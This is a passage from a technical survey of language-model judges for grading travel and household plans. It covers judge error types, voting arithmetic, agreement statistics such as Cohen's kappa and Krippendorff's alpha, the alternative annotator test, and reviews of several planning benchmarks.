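The best model judges were about as accurate as the human raters. This is impressive because the raters had an advantage, since the final labels came from settling their own disagreements. A small model such as Qwen3.5-9B also did well on reports, which are more like itineraries than coding records are.

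The judges made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence. One item required a table row to include a study's title, its statistical test and a particular variable, and the judge passed a row that had other details instead. At other times they invented a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed an answer for describing a software filter without calling it a necessary safeguard. A judge of the Venice plan could make the first kind of mistake by marking "a real rest each day" as met when only Saturday has one, and the second by failing a plan that says "free time" instead of "rest".

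Three of the strongest judges rarely made the same mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on coding records, so a second model could catch some of the first one's errors, at twice the cost.

Developers often save money by giving the judge several items in one call. Peng and colleagues tested this with six models on a fifth of the data. On research reports the effect was mixed, from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding records the effect was severe. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two items per call and 35.4 with five, which brought it down to about the level of guessing. Finding the evidence for one item in a very long record is already hard, and looking for evidence for five at once is harder. A two-day itinerary is much shorter than even the reports, so putting the four Venice items in one call is probably safe, but a developer can easily test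 that.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped a little. Five votes instead of one added at most 1.1 points on reports and 4.3 on coding records, and further votes added almost nothing. The reason is arithmetical. If a judge marks an item correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, a majority of k votes (k being odd) is correct with probability

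P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. With p = 0.8 and three votes, this is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, a clear improvement. With p = 0.4 it is 0.352, so voting makes things worse. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items, and with nine votes its score fell 3.6 points below its score with one. If a judge believes that a crowded boat ride counts as a rest, asking it nine times will only confirm the mistake.

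RuVerBench excludes items that call for subjective preferences, because people couldn't label them reproducibly. It is good evidence that a judge can tell whether Sunday has a free hour, but it doesn't test whether a judge can tell if the walking is manageable.

### Judges compared with attorneys and with code

In *Legal Research Bench* by Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), practising attorneys wrote 413 legal questions with rubrics of about nine yes/no items each. Before relying on a model as judge, the researchers had three attorneys and three models mark the same 341 items, taken from 45 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The models' kappas against the attorneys' majority verdict were between 0.71 and 0.73, while the attorneys' own kappa was 0.64.

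This does not show that the models were better than the attorneys. The attorneys' figure is an average over pairs of attorneys, whereas each model was compared with the majority of three, which contains fewer mistakes than one attorney's answers. If each attorney marked 91% of items correctly and their mistakes were independent, two attorneys would agree on about 84% of items, close to the 83.4% in the study, but a fourth attorney of the same skill would agree with the majority on about 89%. If all the disagreement came from items on which every attorney was equally likely to give either answer, the fourth attorney would agree with the majority on only 83.4%. The models' agreement of 86.5% to 87.4% falls between these cases, so they look about as good as an attorney.

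Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their judge over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest kappa. Gemini wrongly failed 9.7% of items and wrongly passed 2.9%, while GPT-5.4's errors were more even, at 7.0% and 5.6%. They preferred this balance because errors in one direction build up when an answer has to pass every item.

That all-or-nothing rule lowers scores considerably. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points, with each item worth one to three, but only 42.9% of its answers passed every item. The rule suits legal research, where one missing authority can make an answer useless. It would turn every item in the Venice rubric into a hard constraint, so a weighted share of points suits a soft preference better.

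Where a program can do the checking, it may well be more accurate than a language-model judge. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, tested both on 120 records of software agents doing office and other desktop tasks. Code that inspected the final state of the application matched the human annotators' verdict on 113 tasks. A language-model judge, which worked from the agent's actions and screenshots, matched it on 95. The gap was narrower on individual checks, at 97.3% agreement for the code and 92.2% for the judge, but a task had about seven checks on average and a single error could change its verdict.

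Some mistakes hardly showed in the screenshots the judge saw, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate ones. The judge wouldn't have this disadvantage with a travel plan, because it could read the full text. The benchmark also left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check, for instance because someone had to see whether an arrow in a diagram joined the right boxes. The comparison therefore covers only tasks that suit code.

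At first, the code agreed with the annotators only 85.2% of the time. Wei and colleagues repaired it with help from a language model that graded trial runs separately. When the code and the model disagreed, the system worked out which was wrong. In 450 trial tasks, it traced 76 disagreements to the code and fixed 68 of them. The same method would work on a travel plan. A program that searches for the words "free time" would miss a long stop for ice cream, and a judge's disagreement would reveal the gap.

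### Scoring one plan or comparing two

A judge can grade plans one at a time (pointwise scoring) or choose the better of two (pairwise comparison). *TripScore* tested both on itineraries.

Pointwise scoring needs only one call per plan, but the scores tend to bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 models rated pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. GPT-4 had already preferred one answer in each pair. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in another 42.5%. Ratings also varied between runs, and even the most consistent models gave their most common rating less than 80% of the time. If a family's three draft plans all get four stars, or their ratings change from one day to the next, the ratings are little help in choosing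 a plan.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge must choose between two plans. It may favour a plan because of its position in the prompt, so a careful developer runs each comparison twice, once with each plan first. A plan wins if the judge chooses it both times, and the result is a tie if the choice changes with the order. Furuhashi and colleagues ran each comparison ten times, five in each order, and took the majority choice. They counted a five-five split as half right because the human labels had no ties.

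The number of calls rises quickly with the number of plans. Comparing every pair of n plans in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls, which is six for U-Define's three drafts and 90 for ten. Pairwise comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is any good, since the more relaxing of two weekend plans can still be frantic.

A third option is to compare a plan with a reference, an example that somebody already considers good. *Check-Eval* (2024) has a language model list the key points of the reference text and check how many of them the new text covers. The model can also do the reverse, checking how much of the new text the reference supports. This works well for summaries, where the important content is fixed. But two relaxing weekends in Venice can have almost nothing in common, so a plan built around the beach at the Lido would lose points against a reference built around cafés, however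 restful the plan was.

### Reading a score from the model's probabilities

Pointwise scores bunch together partly because the judge has to print a whole number. Before it prints anything, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including "3", "4" and "5". The printed number hides how close the call was. A probability-weighted score keeps that information by multiplying each rating s by its probability p(s) and adding up the results:

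S = Σ s × p(s).

Suppose a judge is about to rate two plans for the family on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Probability for plan A | Probability for plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Weighted score | 0.30 + 2.40 + 1.50 = 4.20 | 1.05 + 2.40 + 0.25 = 3.70 |

Four is the most likely rating for both plans, so they would usually tie, but the weighted score puts plan A half a star ahead. The weighted score also removes chance, because the developer reads the probabilities directly instead of sampling a rating from them.

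Girrbach and colleagues compared this score with printed ratings from one to ten, breaking ties at random. Across ten sets of answer pairs, it raised the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher from 74% to 80% for Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. The two methods did about equally well at matching ratings given by people or by GPT-4. The weighted score seems to be most useful for distinguishing between similar plans.

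With Qwen3 14B, the method lowered accuracy on the pairs from 74% to 64%, evidently because the model's probabilities were a poor guide to its judgments. The method didn't work at all with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, because Prometheus did not follow the instruction to answer with only a number. The developer also needs access to the probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

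A variant is to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This was about as accurate as printed ratings on the answer pairs, and sometimes more accurate. But the probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they tracked graded ratings less well. This is a drawback for preferences that a plan can meet to varying degrees.

Girrbach and colleagues also scored answers using the judge's activations, the lists of numbers that a language model's layers produce as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the point where the judge was about to give its rating, and trained a linear probe on them. The probe is a very small model that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. It learned the weights from pairs of better and worse answers. Some pairs had preference labels from GPT-4, while in others one answer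 came from a strong model and the other from a weak model.

For some of the judges whose probabilities were not useful, probes were more accurate than printed ratings on the answer pairs. Accuracy rose from 66% to 73% for Prometheus and from 74% to 78% for Qwen3 14B. The probes were worse than the best alternatives at matching graded ratings, possibly because their training pushed scores towards the extremes.

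A probe also measures only the distinction it was trained on. A probe trained to separate strong models' answers from weak models' might give an itinerary a high score because it is well written. To train one to measure pace, a developer would need pairs of itineraries in which people had marked the more relaxing one, as well as access to the model's activations.

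## Measuring agreement between a judge and human raters

There are several ways to measure how well a judge's grades match the grades people gave the same plans. The same judge can look good on one measure and useless on another.

### One hundred itineraries

Suppose a judge and a human rater each decide whether 100 Venice itineraries have a relaxed pace:

| | Rater passes | Rater fails | Total |
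|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the rater give the same verdict on 80 of the 100 itineraries, so their raw agreement is 80%. A judge that passed every itinerary without reading it would also have scored 80%, because the rater passed 80 of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by working out how often the two would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. The judge passes 90% of itineraries and the rater 80%, so by chance both would pass an itinerary 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 74%. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

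κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23.

The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. The real judge scores a little higher, but it caught only five of the 20 itineraries that the rater found too rushed. With a sample of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval for its kappa is also wide, from about 0 to 0.46.

Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad plans as well as on the judge. If the judge and the human rater had both passed 40 itineraries, both failed 40, and each passed 10 that the other failed, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.60. Comparing a kappa from a batch of mostly good plans with one from a mixed batch is therefore misleading. A developer testing whether a judge detects rushed plans should include plenty of them.

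### Which statistic answers which question

With star ratings, ordinary kappa treats a four against a five as no better than a one against a five. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance).

A common choice is to weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four stars counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

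Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) explain in *AltRA-Test* that alpha has the advantage of working with more than two raters, missing ratings, and either unordered categories or ordered scales. For the 100 itineraries, alpha is 0.22, slightly below kappa, because it pools the judge's and the rater's verdicts before calculating the expected disagreement.

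Rank correlation looks only at the order of the plans and ignores the size of the ratings. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two ratings, in stars. The table shows how far these statistics can diverge when a rater gives five plans 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars:

| | Generous judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stars for the five plans | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| Exact agreement | 20% | 80% |
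| Kappa | 0 | 0.75 |
| Weighted kappa (squared) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 stars | 0.8 stars |

The generous judge and the erratic judge have the same mean absolute error. The generous judge would be useful for sorting plans, although it can't separate the best two. Its ratings would be a poor guide to whether a plan deserves four stars unless one star were subtracted from each. The erratic judge rates four plans exactly right but gives the most relaxing plan a single star.

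Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) report several of these figures for one judge in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law problems. GPT-5.4-mini gave each of 45 exam solutions a mark out of 100, and three reviewers from a group of five also marked each solution. The judge's marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, so the two sets of marks rose and fell together fairly closely. Kappa for the pass/fail decision was 0.60. The judge's mark was off by 10.8 points on average, but its errors in the two directions cancelled out, leaving its average mark just 0.01 points below the reviewers'. A judge with similar errors could compare the average quality of two trip planners quite well but still badly misjudge an individual itinerary.

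### How well people agree with one another

A kappa of 0.60 means little unless we know how well people do on the same task. The usual baseline is the human agreement rate, which is how often raters agree with one another, but it is easy to misuse.

In the German exam study, the highest and lowest of the three marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. This gap between extremes isn't directly comparable to the judge's error of 10.8 points, which is a distance from an average. If reviewers' marks follow a normal distribution, a typical range of 23.9 points implies that a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points away from the average of the other three. The judge's error is slightly smaller than that, but the margin is much narrower than the difference between 10.8 and 23.9.

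Majority votes cause the same problem, because a judge measured against a majority has an easier task than a rater measured against another rater, just as the models that Drozdov and colleagues compared with attorneys had an easier task. Individual raters don't match the majority perfectly either, and Omar and colleagues point out that the best achievable score therefore varies from task to task. Without knowing the best achievable score for a task, a developer can't tell whether 70% agreement with the majority is good.

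Measuring each rater against the majority sets the ceiling too high, because the rater's own vote is part of the majority. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins. Any two of them agree half the time, but each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because a rater is outvoted only when both of the others choose the opposite answer. A judge that also flipped a coin would be exactly as good as the raters but would match their majority only 50% of the time.

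### Whether a judge may replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) avoid both problems in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* ("annotator" is another word for rater). Their test sets aside one rater at a time and compares both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters. The test needs at least three raters, and Calderon et al. recommend 50 to 100 items.

Suppose two raters and the judge label an itinerary relaxed, and a third rater labels it rushed. When the test sets the third rater aside, the judge wins because it agrees with both remaining raters, while the third rater agrees with neither. When the test sets the first rater aside, the judge and that rater each agree with one of the remaining two, and this tie counts as a success for both.

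Repeating this for every itinerary gives two proportions for each rater. One, ρ_judge, is the share of itineraries on which the judge did at least as well as the rater. The other, ρ_rater, is the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if a statistical test supports

ρ_judge > ρ_rater − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

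Because of the allowance, a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Suppose the judge does at least as well as an expert on 75% of itineraries, while the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The gap of 0.10 is within the allowance of 0.2, so the judge will count as beating that expert if the sample is large enough.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of chat questions on which Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4o's answers matched the majority 68% of the time there, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o would therefore have passed under the older comparison of agreement rates, but it didn't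 beat any of the experts in the main test.

Results also varied within a dataset. When the task was to describe photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but had trouble with shape. Testing each item of a rubric separately therefore makes sense. A judge might be a good substitute for a human rater on whether the family has free time, but not on whether the walking is manageable for the children.

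Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible judge under their test would always give the majority's answer for pass/fail verdicts and the average rating for numerical ratings scored by squared error. The test is therefore suitable for checking whether a judge can predict what most raters consider relaxing, but a judge can pass it and still be of no use to a parent with unusual tastes.

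A small panel makes the test's result very uncertain. Nagl and colleagues applied the test to six judges, and two passed when the solutions were written by people, with or without AI help. Each of the two beat three of the five reviewers, but the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. On solutions written entirely by language models, its winning rate fell to zero. This is worrying for anyone judging generated plans, although each reviewer had marked only about nine such solutions, too few for the test to detect much. The judge's correlation with the reviewers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64, so the small sample is probably not the whole explanation.

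Omar and colleagues designed a version for datasets in which many people each rate only a few items. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the replacement reliably lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the original disagreement (1 − alpha). For example, if the raters' alpha is 0.50, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.45.

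Researchers tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. On a dataset about persuasiveness, the human raters' alpha was 0.31, and it fell to 0.18 or lower when a rating from any of the 11 judges replaced one of theirs. One image dataset had reference labels, which the researchers used to check the test. Eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

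The test stops being informative when raters hardly agree, because a bad judge can then barely lower their agreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once the raters' alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that. A developer should find out whether raters agree about pace before testing whether a judge agrees with them.

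### Plans with more than one defensible rating

Raters may also disagree because more than one answer is reasonable. A day with an early start and a long afternoon break could reasonably be called relaxed or rushed. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Many rating tasks still require raters to choose one answer, which is a problem if human raters and model judges resolve these cases differently.

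Suppose that 40 of 100 itineraries are clearly relaxed, 20 are clearly rushed and 40 are ambiguous. The raters label the ambiguous ones relaxed. Judge A classifies the same 40 as ambiguous but labels them all rushed when forced to choose, so it agrees with the raters on 60 itineraries. Judge B labels the ambiguous ones relaxed, but does the same for ten of the clearly rushed ones, so it agrees with the raters on 90. A developer who chose the judge with higher agreement would pick B, even though B mislabelled ten clear cases and A mislabelled none.

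Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters give a response set, meaning every answer they find reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. The 31% is the worst case, so it doesn't show how much a typical developer would lose.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices don't contain enough information to reconstruct the response sets, even if raters never make mistakes. If 60% of raters call a day relaxed, 60% may be sure it is and 40% sure it isn't, or everyone may think both answers are reasonable and more of them happened to pick "relaxed".

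For a yes/no question, a third option solves this, as long as raters always choose it when both answers seem reasonable. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with this option worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. For a developer with a small budget, rewording the question to include the option may help more than hiring more raters.

### Correcting an agreement figure for noise

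Another approach is to estimate how much the raters' mistakes have lowered the judge's score. An appendix to *TripScore* does this for its scoring scheme, which combines rules with a language model. Three travel experts looked at each pair of itineraries and chose the first, the second or neither. On average, two experts made the same choice 71.69% of the time. The scheme matched the experts' preferences on 60.29% of pairs.

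The calculation assumes that each pair has one right answer among K = 3 options. An expert finds it with probability r and otherwise picks one of the two wrong options at random. Two experts agree if both are right, which has probability r², or if both pick the same wrong option, which has probability (1 − r)²/(K − 1). So

r² + (1 − r)²/2 = 0.7169, which gives r = 0.839.

If the scheme is right with probability m and makes mistakes in the same way, it agrees with an expert with probability

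mr + (1 − m)(1 − r)/2 = 0.6029, which gives m = 0.689.

Dividing 0.689 by 0.839 gives 0.821, so the appendix concludes that the scheme achieves about 82.1% of the human ceiling.

The second equation does not match the way the 60.29% was obtained, however. It describes a comparison with one expert who has three options. The researchers actually compared the scheme with the majority of three experts, and only on pairs where the majority preferred one of the two itineraries, which leaves two options. Under the appendix's own assumptions, at least two of the three experts pick the better itinerary with probability 0.931 and the worse one with probability 0.018. When a majority picks an itinerary, it is therefore right about 98% of the time. The equation becomes

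0.98m + 0.02(1 − m) = 0.6029, which gives m ≈ 0.61.

This recalculation and the comparisons that follow are the present author's. The correction for noise is tiny because the majority vote has already removed most of the noise. The original formula also inflates the scores of bad judges. A judge that flipped a coin would match the majority on 50% of pairs, and the formula would convert this to 0.55, or 66% of the human ceiling.

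How good 0.61 is depends on why the experts disagreed. If they disagreed because of random mistakes, as the appendix assumes, an expert who prefers one of the itineraries is right 91% of the time. The scheme's score is then only about a quarter of the way from chance (0.5) to an expert's accuracy (0.91).

Suppose instead that 57% of the pairs were toss-ups on which the experts chose an itinerary at random, and that they always agreed on the rest. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time. No judge could be expected to match the majority on more than 72% of pairs, and the scheme would have been right on about 74% of the pairs that had a better itinerary. The appendix checks its model by predicting how often all three experts agree, but this barely separates the two explanations. The predicted rate is about 59% with random mistakes and about 58% with toss-ups, and the observed rate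 was 59%. Asking the experts whether both choices were reasonable would have been more informative.

### Judges that agree with one another

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a good reason to check model judges against human raters, not just against one another, even though human ratings are expensive. The study used 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 wrote a legal assessment of each case. Three senior law students and three models then compared its assessments with the Court's own reasoning and rated, from one to five, how thoroughly it had carried out each of four steps.

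Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges but only 0.09 among the students. The rank correlation with the students' average was 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The judges evidently shared some way of grading, but it was not what the students were looking for; as the researchers put it, "reliability is not validity". Three judges of the Venice trip could likewise agree closely because they all equate "relaxed" with few attractions, and so all pass a day that consists of one exhausting four-hour museum visit.

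The students' alpha was low even though their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Most of their ratings were fours and fives, so chance agreement was high, as it was for the 100 itineraries.

Ratings that vary so little also make it hard to evaluate a judge. If one student's ratings have a reliability of about 0.09, the standard formula for averaging gives the mean of three students' ratings a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then have a correlation of only about √0.23 = 0.48 with that mean. Compared with that maximum, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable, but Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. The study gives stronger evidence that agreement among judges can't replace human ratings than that these judges graded badly.

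The judges did better at comparing whole sets of answers. GPT-5.4 answered using three prompts, and all three students and all three judges ranked the resulting sets in the same order, with an expert's step-by-step instructions first, the Court's official guide second and no guidance last. This is a modest success, since three prompts have only six possible orders, but it suggests that a judge may be able to tell which of two planners is better even if its ratings of single plans are not yet reliable.

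## Judges tested on travel and household plans

Studies that compare judges with people on actual plans report very different levels of agreement. In one, a judge's ratings of 100 itineraries matched human ratings with a weighted kappa of 0.82. In another, the most accurate of five judges chose the travel experts' preferred itinerary only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this difference probably comes from which plans the researchers included and how they collected the human ratings.

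### 203 experts and 1,468 pairs of itineraries

The 60% figure comes from *TripScore*, a paper mostly by researchers at the travel company Trip.com. They began with logs from a planning service, where 39.3% of users gave only a destination and a length of stay, 38.3% typed a request in their own words, and 22.4% ticked preferences on a list.

GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B each planned trips for 3,000 requests. A feasibility check removed itineraries that broke a formatting or common-sense rule, for example by scheduling a visit when the attraction was closed. This left 1,468 pairs of itineraries, each pair by two different models for the same request. The researchers recruited 203 professional trip designers with at least two years' experience and gave them destinations they knew.

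Three experts compared each pair of itineraries. They could choose "neither" only if neither itinerary was good enough, so an expert who found both equally good still had to pick one. On average, two experts agreed 71.69% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, which is usually called moderate agreement.

The experts said which itinerary was better overall. An expert might have preferred a plan for its hotel or landmarks without considering pace, so the study tests judges on the general quality of workable plans, including their pace.

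### A score made of rules and a judge

The researchers' own evaluator, the hybrid of rules and a language model, gives a plan the score

R = S_form + S_com + w₃S_soft + w₄S_pref.

The first two terms are the feasibility gate. A feasible plan gets one point for format and one for common sense. A plan that breaks a commonsense rule gets a total of 0, and one that breaks a format rule gets −3, so neither can outscore a feasible plan. S_soft is an average score for general quality, and S_pref is an average score for the user's own preferences. Both range from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted the weights to the experts' choices.

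Rules score most of the quality criteria, including pace. A traveller who ticks "moderate", for example, should have six to eight hours of activities a day. A day within that range scores 1, a day less than two hours outside it scores 0.5, and any other day scores 0. A weekend with seven hours on Saturday and nine on Sunday would average 0.75.

The language model gives each plan two ratings from one to five, one for covering the famous sights and one for having enough variety. When a user has typed a request, the model also rates how well the plan fulfils it. The prompt for that rating lists ten aspects to consider, including the pace of the trip.

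The language model's ratings strongly affect how planning systems rank when users type their requests. The researchers ranked the systems by the full score and then by the quality rules alone, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.85 when users' preferences came from a list, but −0.07 when users typed requests such as "keep a relaxing pace". For typed requests, ranking by the language model's ratings without the quality rules gave a tau of 0.88 with the full score. This doesn't show that the ratings are right, because the full score already includes them.

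### How often the judges chose the experts' itinerary

To see whether the rules helped, the researchers also tested judges without them. These judges received the criteria in a prompt and did the whole evaluation themselves. In pairwise comparison, the judge had to choose one of the two itineraries. In pointwise scoring, it scored each itinerary out of 100, and the one with the higher score counted as its choice. The correct answer was again the experts' majority choice, and pairs without a majority were left out.

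The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The coin-toss column is calculated from the two columns before it and gives the percentage that pointwise scoring would have got right if ties had been broken by coin toss.

| Model | Pairwise | Pointwise, ties count as wrong | Pointwise, ties excluded | Pointwise, coin toss for ties | Hybrid of rules and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
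| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2 | 51.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 43.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.5 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.5 | 47.4 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 56.5 |

When ties are broken at random, pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring are within 1.5 points of each other for every model. Pairwise comparison does much better if ties count as wrong, but almost entirely because the pairwise judges weren't allowed to tie. In pointwise scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 gave both itineraries the same score in about 30% of pairs, even on a 100-point scale. The judges apparently learned very little from seeing the plans side by side that they hadn't learned from reading them separately.

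The differences between models are also uncertain. Nine of the ten figures in the pairwise and ties-as-wrong columns correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 213, so the test set was probably about that size. At that size, a result of 60% has a 95% margin of error of nearly seven points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very likely better than guessing, but the 54.5% for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could easily be due to chance.

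The hybrid's results are just as uncertain. With Gemini 3 Flash, its 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 67%, which includes the best plain judge's 60.1%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, its lead over pairwise comparison is only two or three pairs of itineraries. The hybrid beat pairwise comparison with all four models tested, by 1.1 to 3.4 points. This is mildly encouraging, but the four versions share the same rules, so their results are not independent. A better reason to use the hybrid is that a developer can see exactly how it scored the pace.

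The prompts may have hurt the plain judges' performance. The judges had to print a verdict without an explanation, and two of the four groups of criteria in the prompts were hard constraints that every itinerary in the test had already met. A prompt about quality alone, or a newer model, might do better. Disagreements among the experts also limit how well any judge could perform.

### Studies that report closer agreement

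The weighted kappa of 0.82 comes from *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026). They put together 100 travel plans with deliberately different levels of personalisation. Three people independently rated how well each plan matched the user's profile and request on a scale of one to five, and GPT-4o did the same. The kappa used linear weights, so a four-point disagreement counted four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

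Nimasha and colleagues then used the judge to test their planner. Plans made from the request alone averaged 40% for personalisation, and plans that also used the traveller's profile averaged 87%. A judge doesn't have to be very precise to detect a difference that large. It also helps that a reader can check much of the answer against the text, for example by looking for Murano in the plan when the profile mentions an interest in glassmaking.

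*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that plan a trip in a simulated group chat. The agent has to find out what up to six travellers want, settle their conflicts and produce an itinerary. Gemini 3 Flash then rates the whole conversation from one to five on five dimensions. Only one dimension, "plan humanization", covers whether the plan suits people, for instance by leaving time for meals and rest and taking account of children or elderly travellers.

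Three annotators rated 100 of the conversations on the same dimensions. The judge's rating differed from an annotator's by 0.77 points on average. The researchers compare this with a human figure of 0.62 and conclude that the judge adds only a little disagreement. But 0.62 is the average distance between an annotator's rating and the median of all three, which understates how much the annotators differed from each other. For three ratings a ≤ b ≤ c, the average distance to the median is (c − a)/3, while the average distance between pairs of ratings is 2(c − a)/3, twice as much. Two annotators therefore differed by about 1.24 points on average, more than the 0.77 points between the judge and an annotator.

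This result is weaker evidence for the judge's accuracy than it seems, because annotators who differ by 1.24 points don't agree closely. Two people who picked ratings from one to five at random would differ by 1.6 points on average. When human ratings vary this much, a judge can get a low average error just by staying near the middle of the scale. The published figures also average over all five dimensions, so the judge's accuracy on rest and suitability could be better or worse than the average.

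*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, used the same method on 100 conversations about travel. The judge's error was 0.52 and the human figure was 0.48, which again doubles, to 0.96, when one annotator is compared with another. All 100 conversations came from GPT-5.1, so there were probably fewer very bad ones, and fewer chances for the judge or the annotators to be far off. The four dimensions covered reasoning, use of information, presentation and the questions the agent asked. None directly measured whether an itinerary suited the traveller, so the study is weak evidence about soft preferences.

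### Household plans

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 307 household problems, such as opening a tight jar of pickles. The agent doesn't know at first which tools are missing or what the user dislikes. It proposes a plan, learns which constraints the plan breaks, and tries again. Three language models then rate the plan from one to five on eight dimensions, including safety and whether it would work.

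Eight annotators with PhD-level training rated 240 final plans on the same dimensions. More than 80% of their ratings were within one point of the judges' average. On six of the eight dimensions, their ratings matched that average exactly in at least 60% of cases.

Agreement within one point is a weak test when most plans get high ratings. The judges' average rating across the ten planning models was 4.98 for whether the user could carry out the plan without help, 4.77 for concreteness and 4.75 for the order of the steps. A judge that gave every plan a five on these dimensions would seldom be more than a point off if people rated the plans about as highly. Similarly, the law students' ratings in the study by Raina and colleagues were usually within a point of each other, but their alpha was very low. In the household study, exact agreement fell below 60% only for physical plausibility and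 effectiveness, where the judges' averages were lower, at 4.08 and 3.72.

Only one person rated each plan, so there is no rate of agreement between humans for comparison. The eight dimensions also leave out the user's wishes, such as avoiding tools that get very hot. Separate judges checked those, and any violation made the plan fail, which turns these preferences into hard constraints. The annotators saw the violations that the judge had found, but they were asked only to rate the feedback to the agent. They gave it 4.45 out of five for being reasonable and 4.66 for expressing the violations clearly. This suggests that the feedback made sense to people, but they might have found different violations if they had looked for themselves.

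### Checking a judge's reasons, or not checking at all

In *Trip+*, four models from different companies play the traveller and explain each score they give. The benchmark uses their median score to limit the effect of any one outlier. Chen and colleagues also had people check whether the explanations were sound in 50 sampled cases, which covered 1,825 activities.

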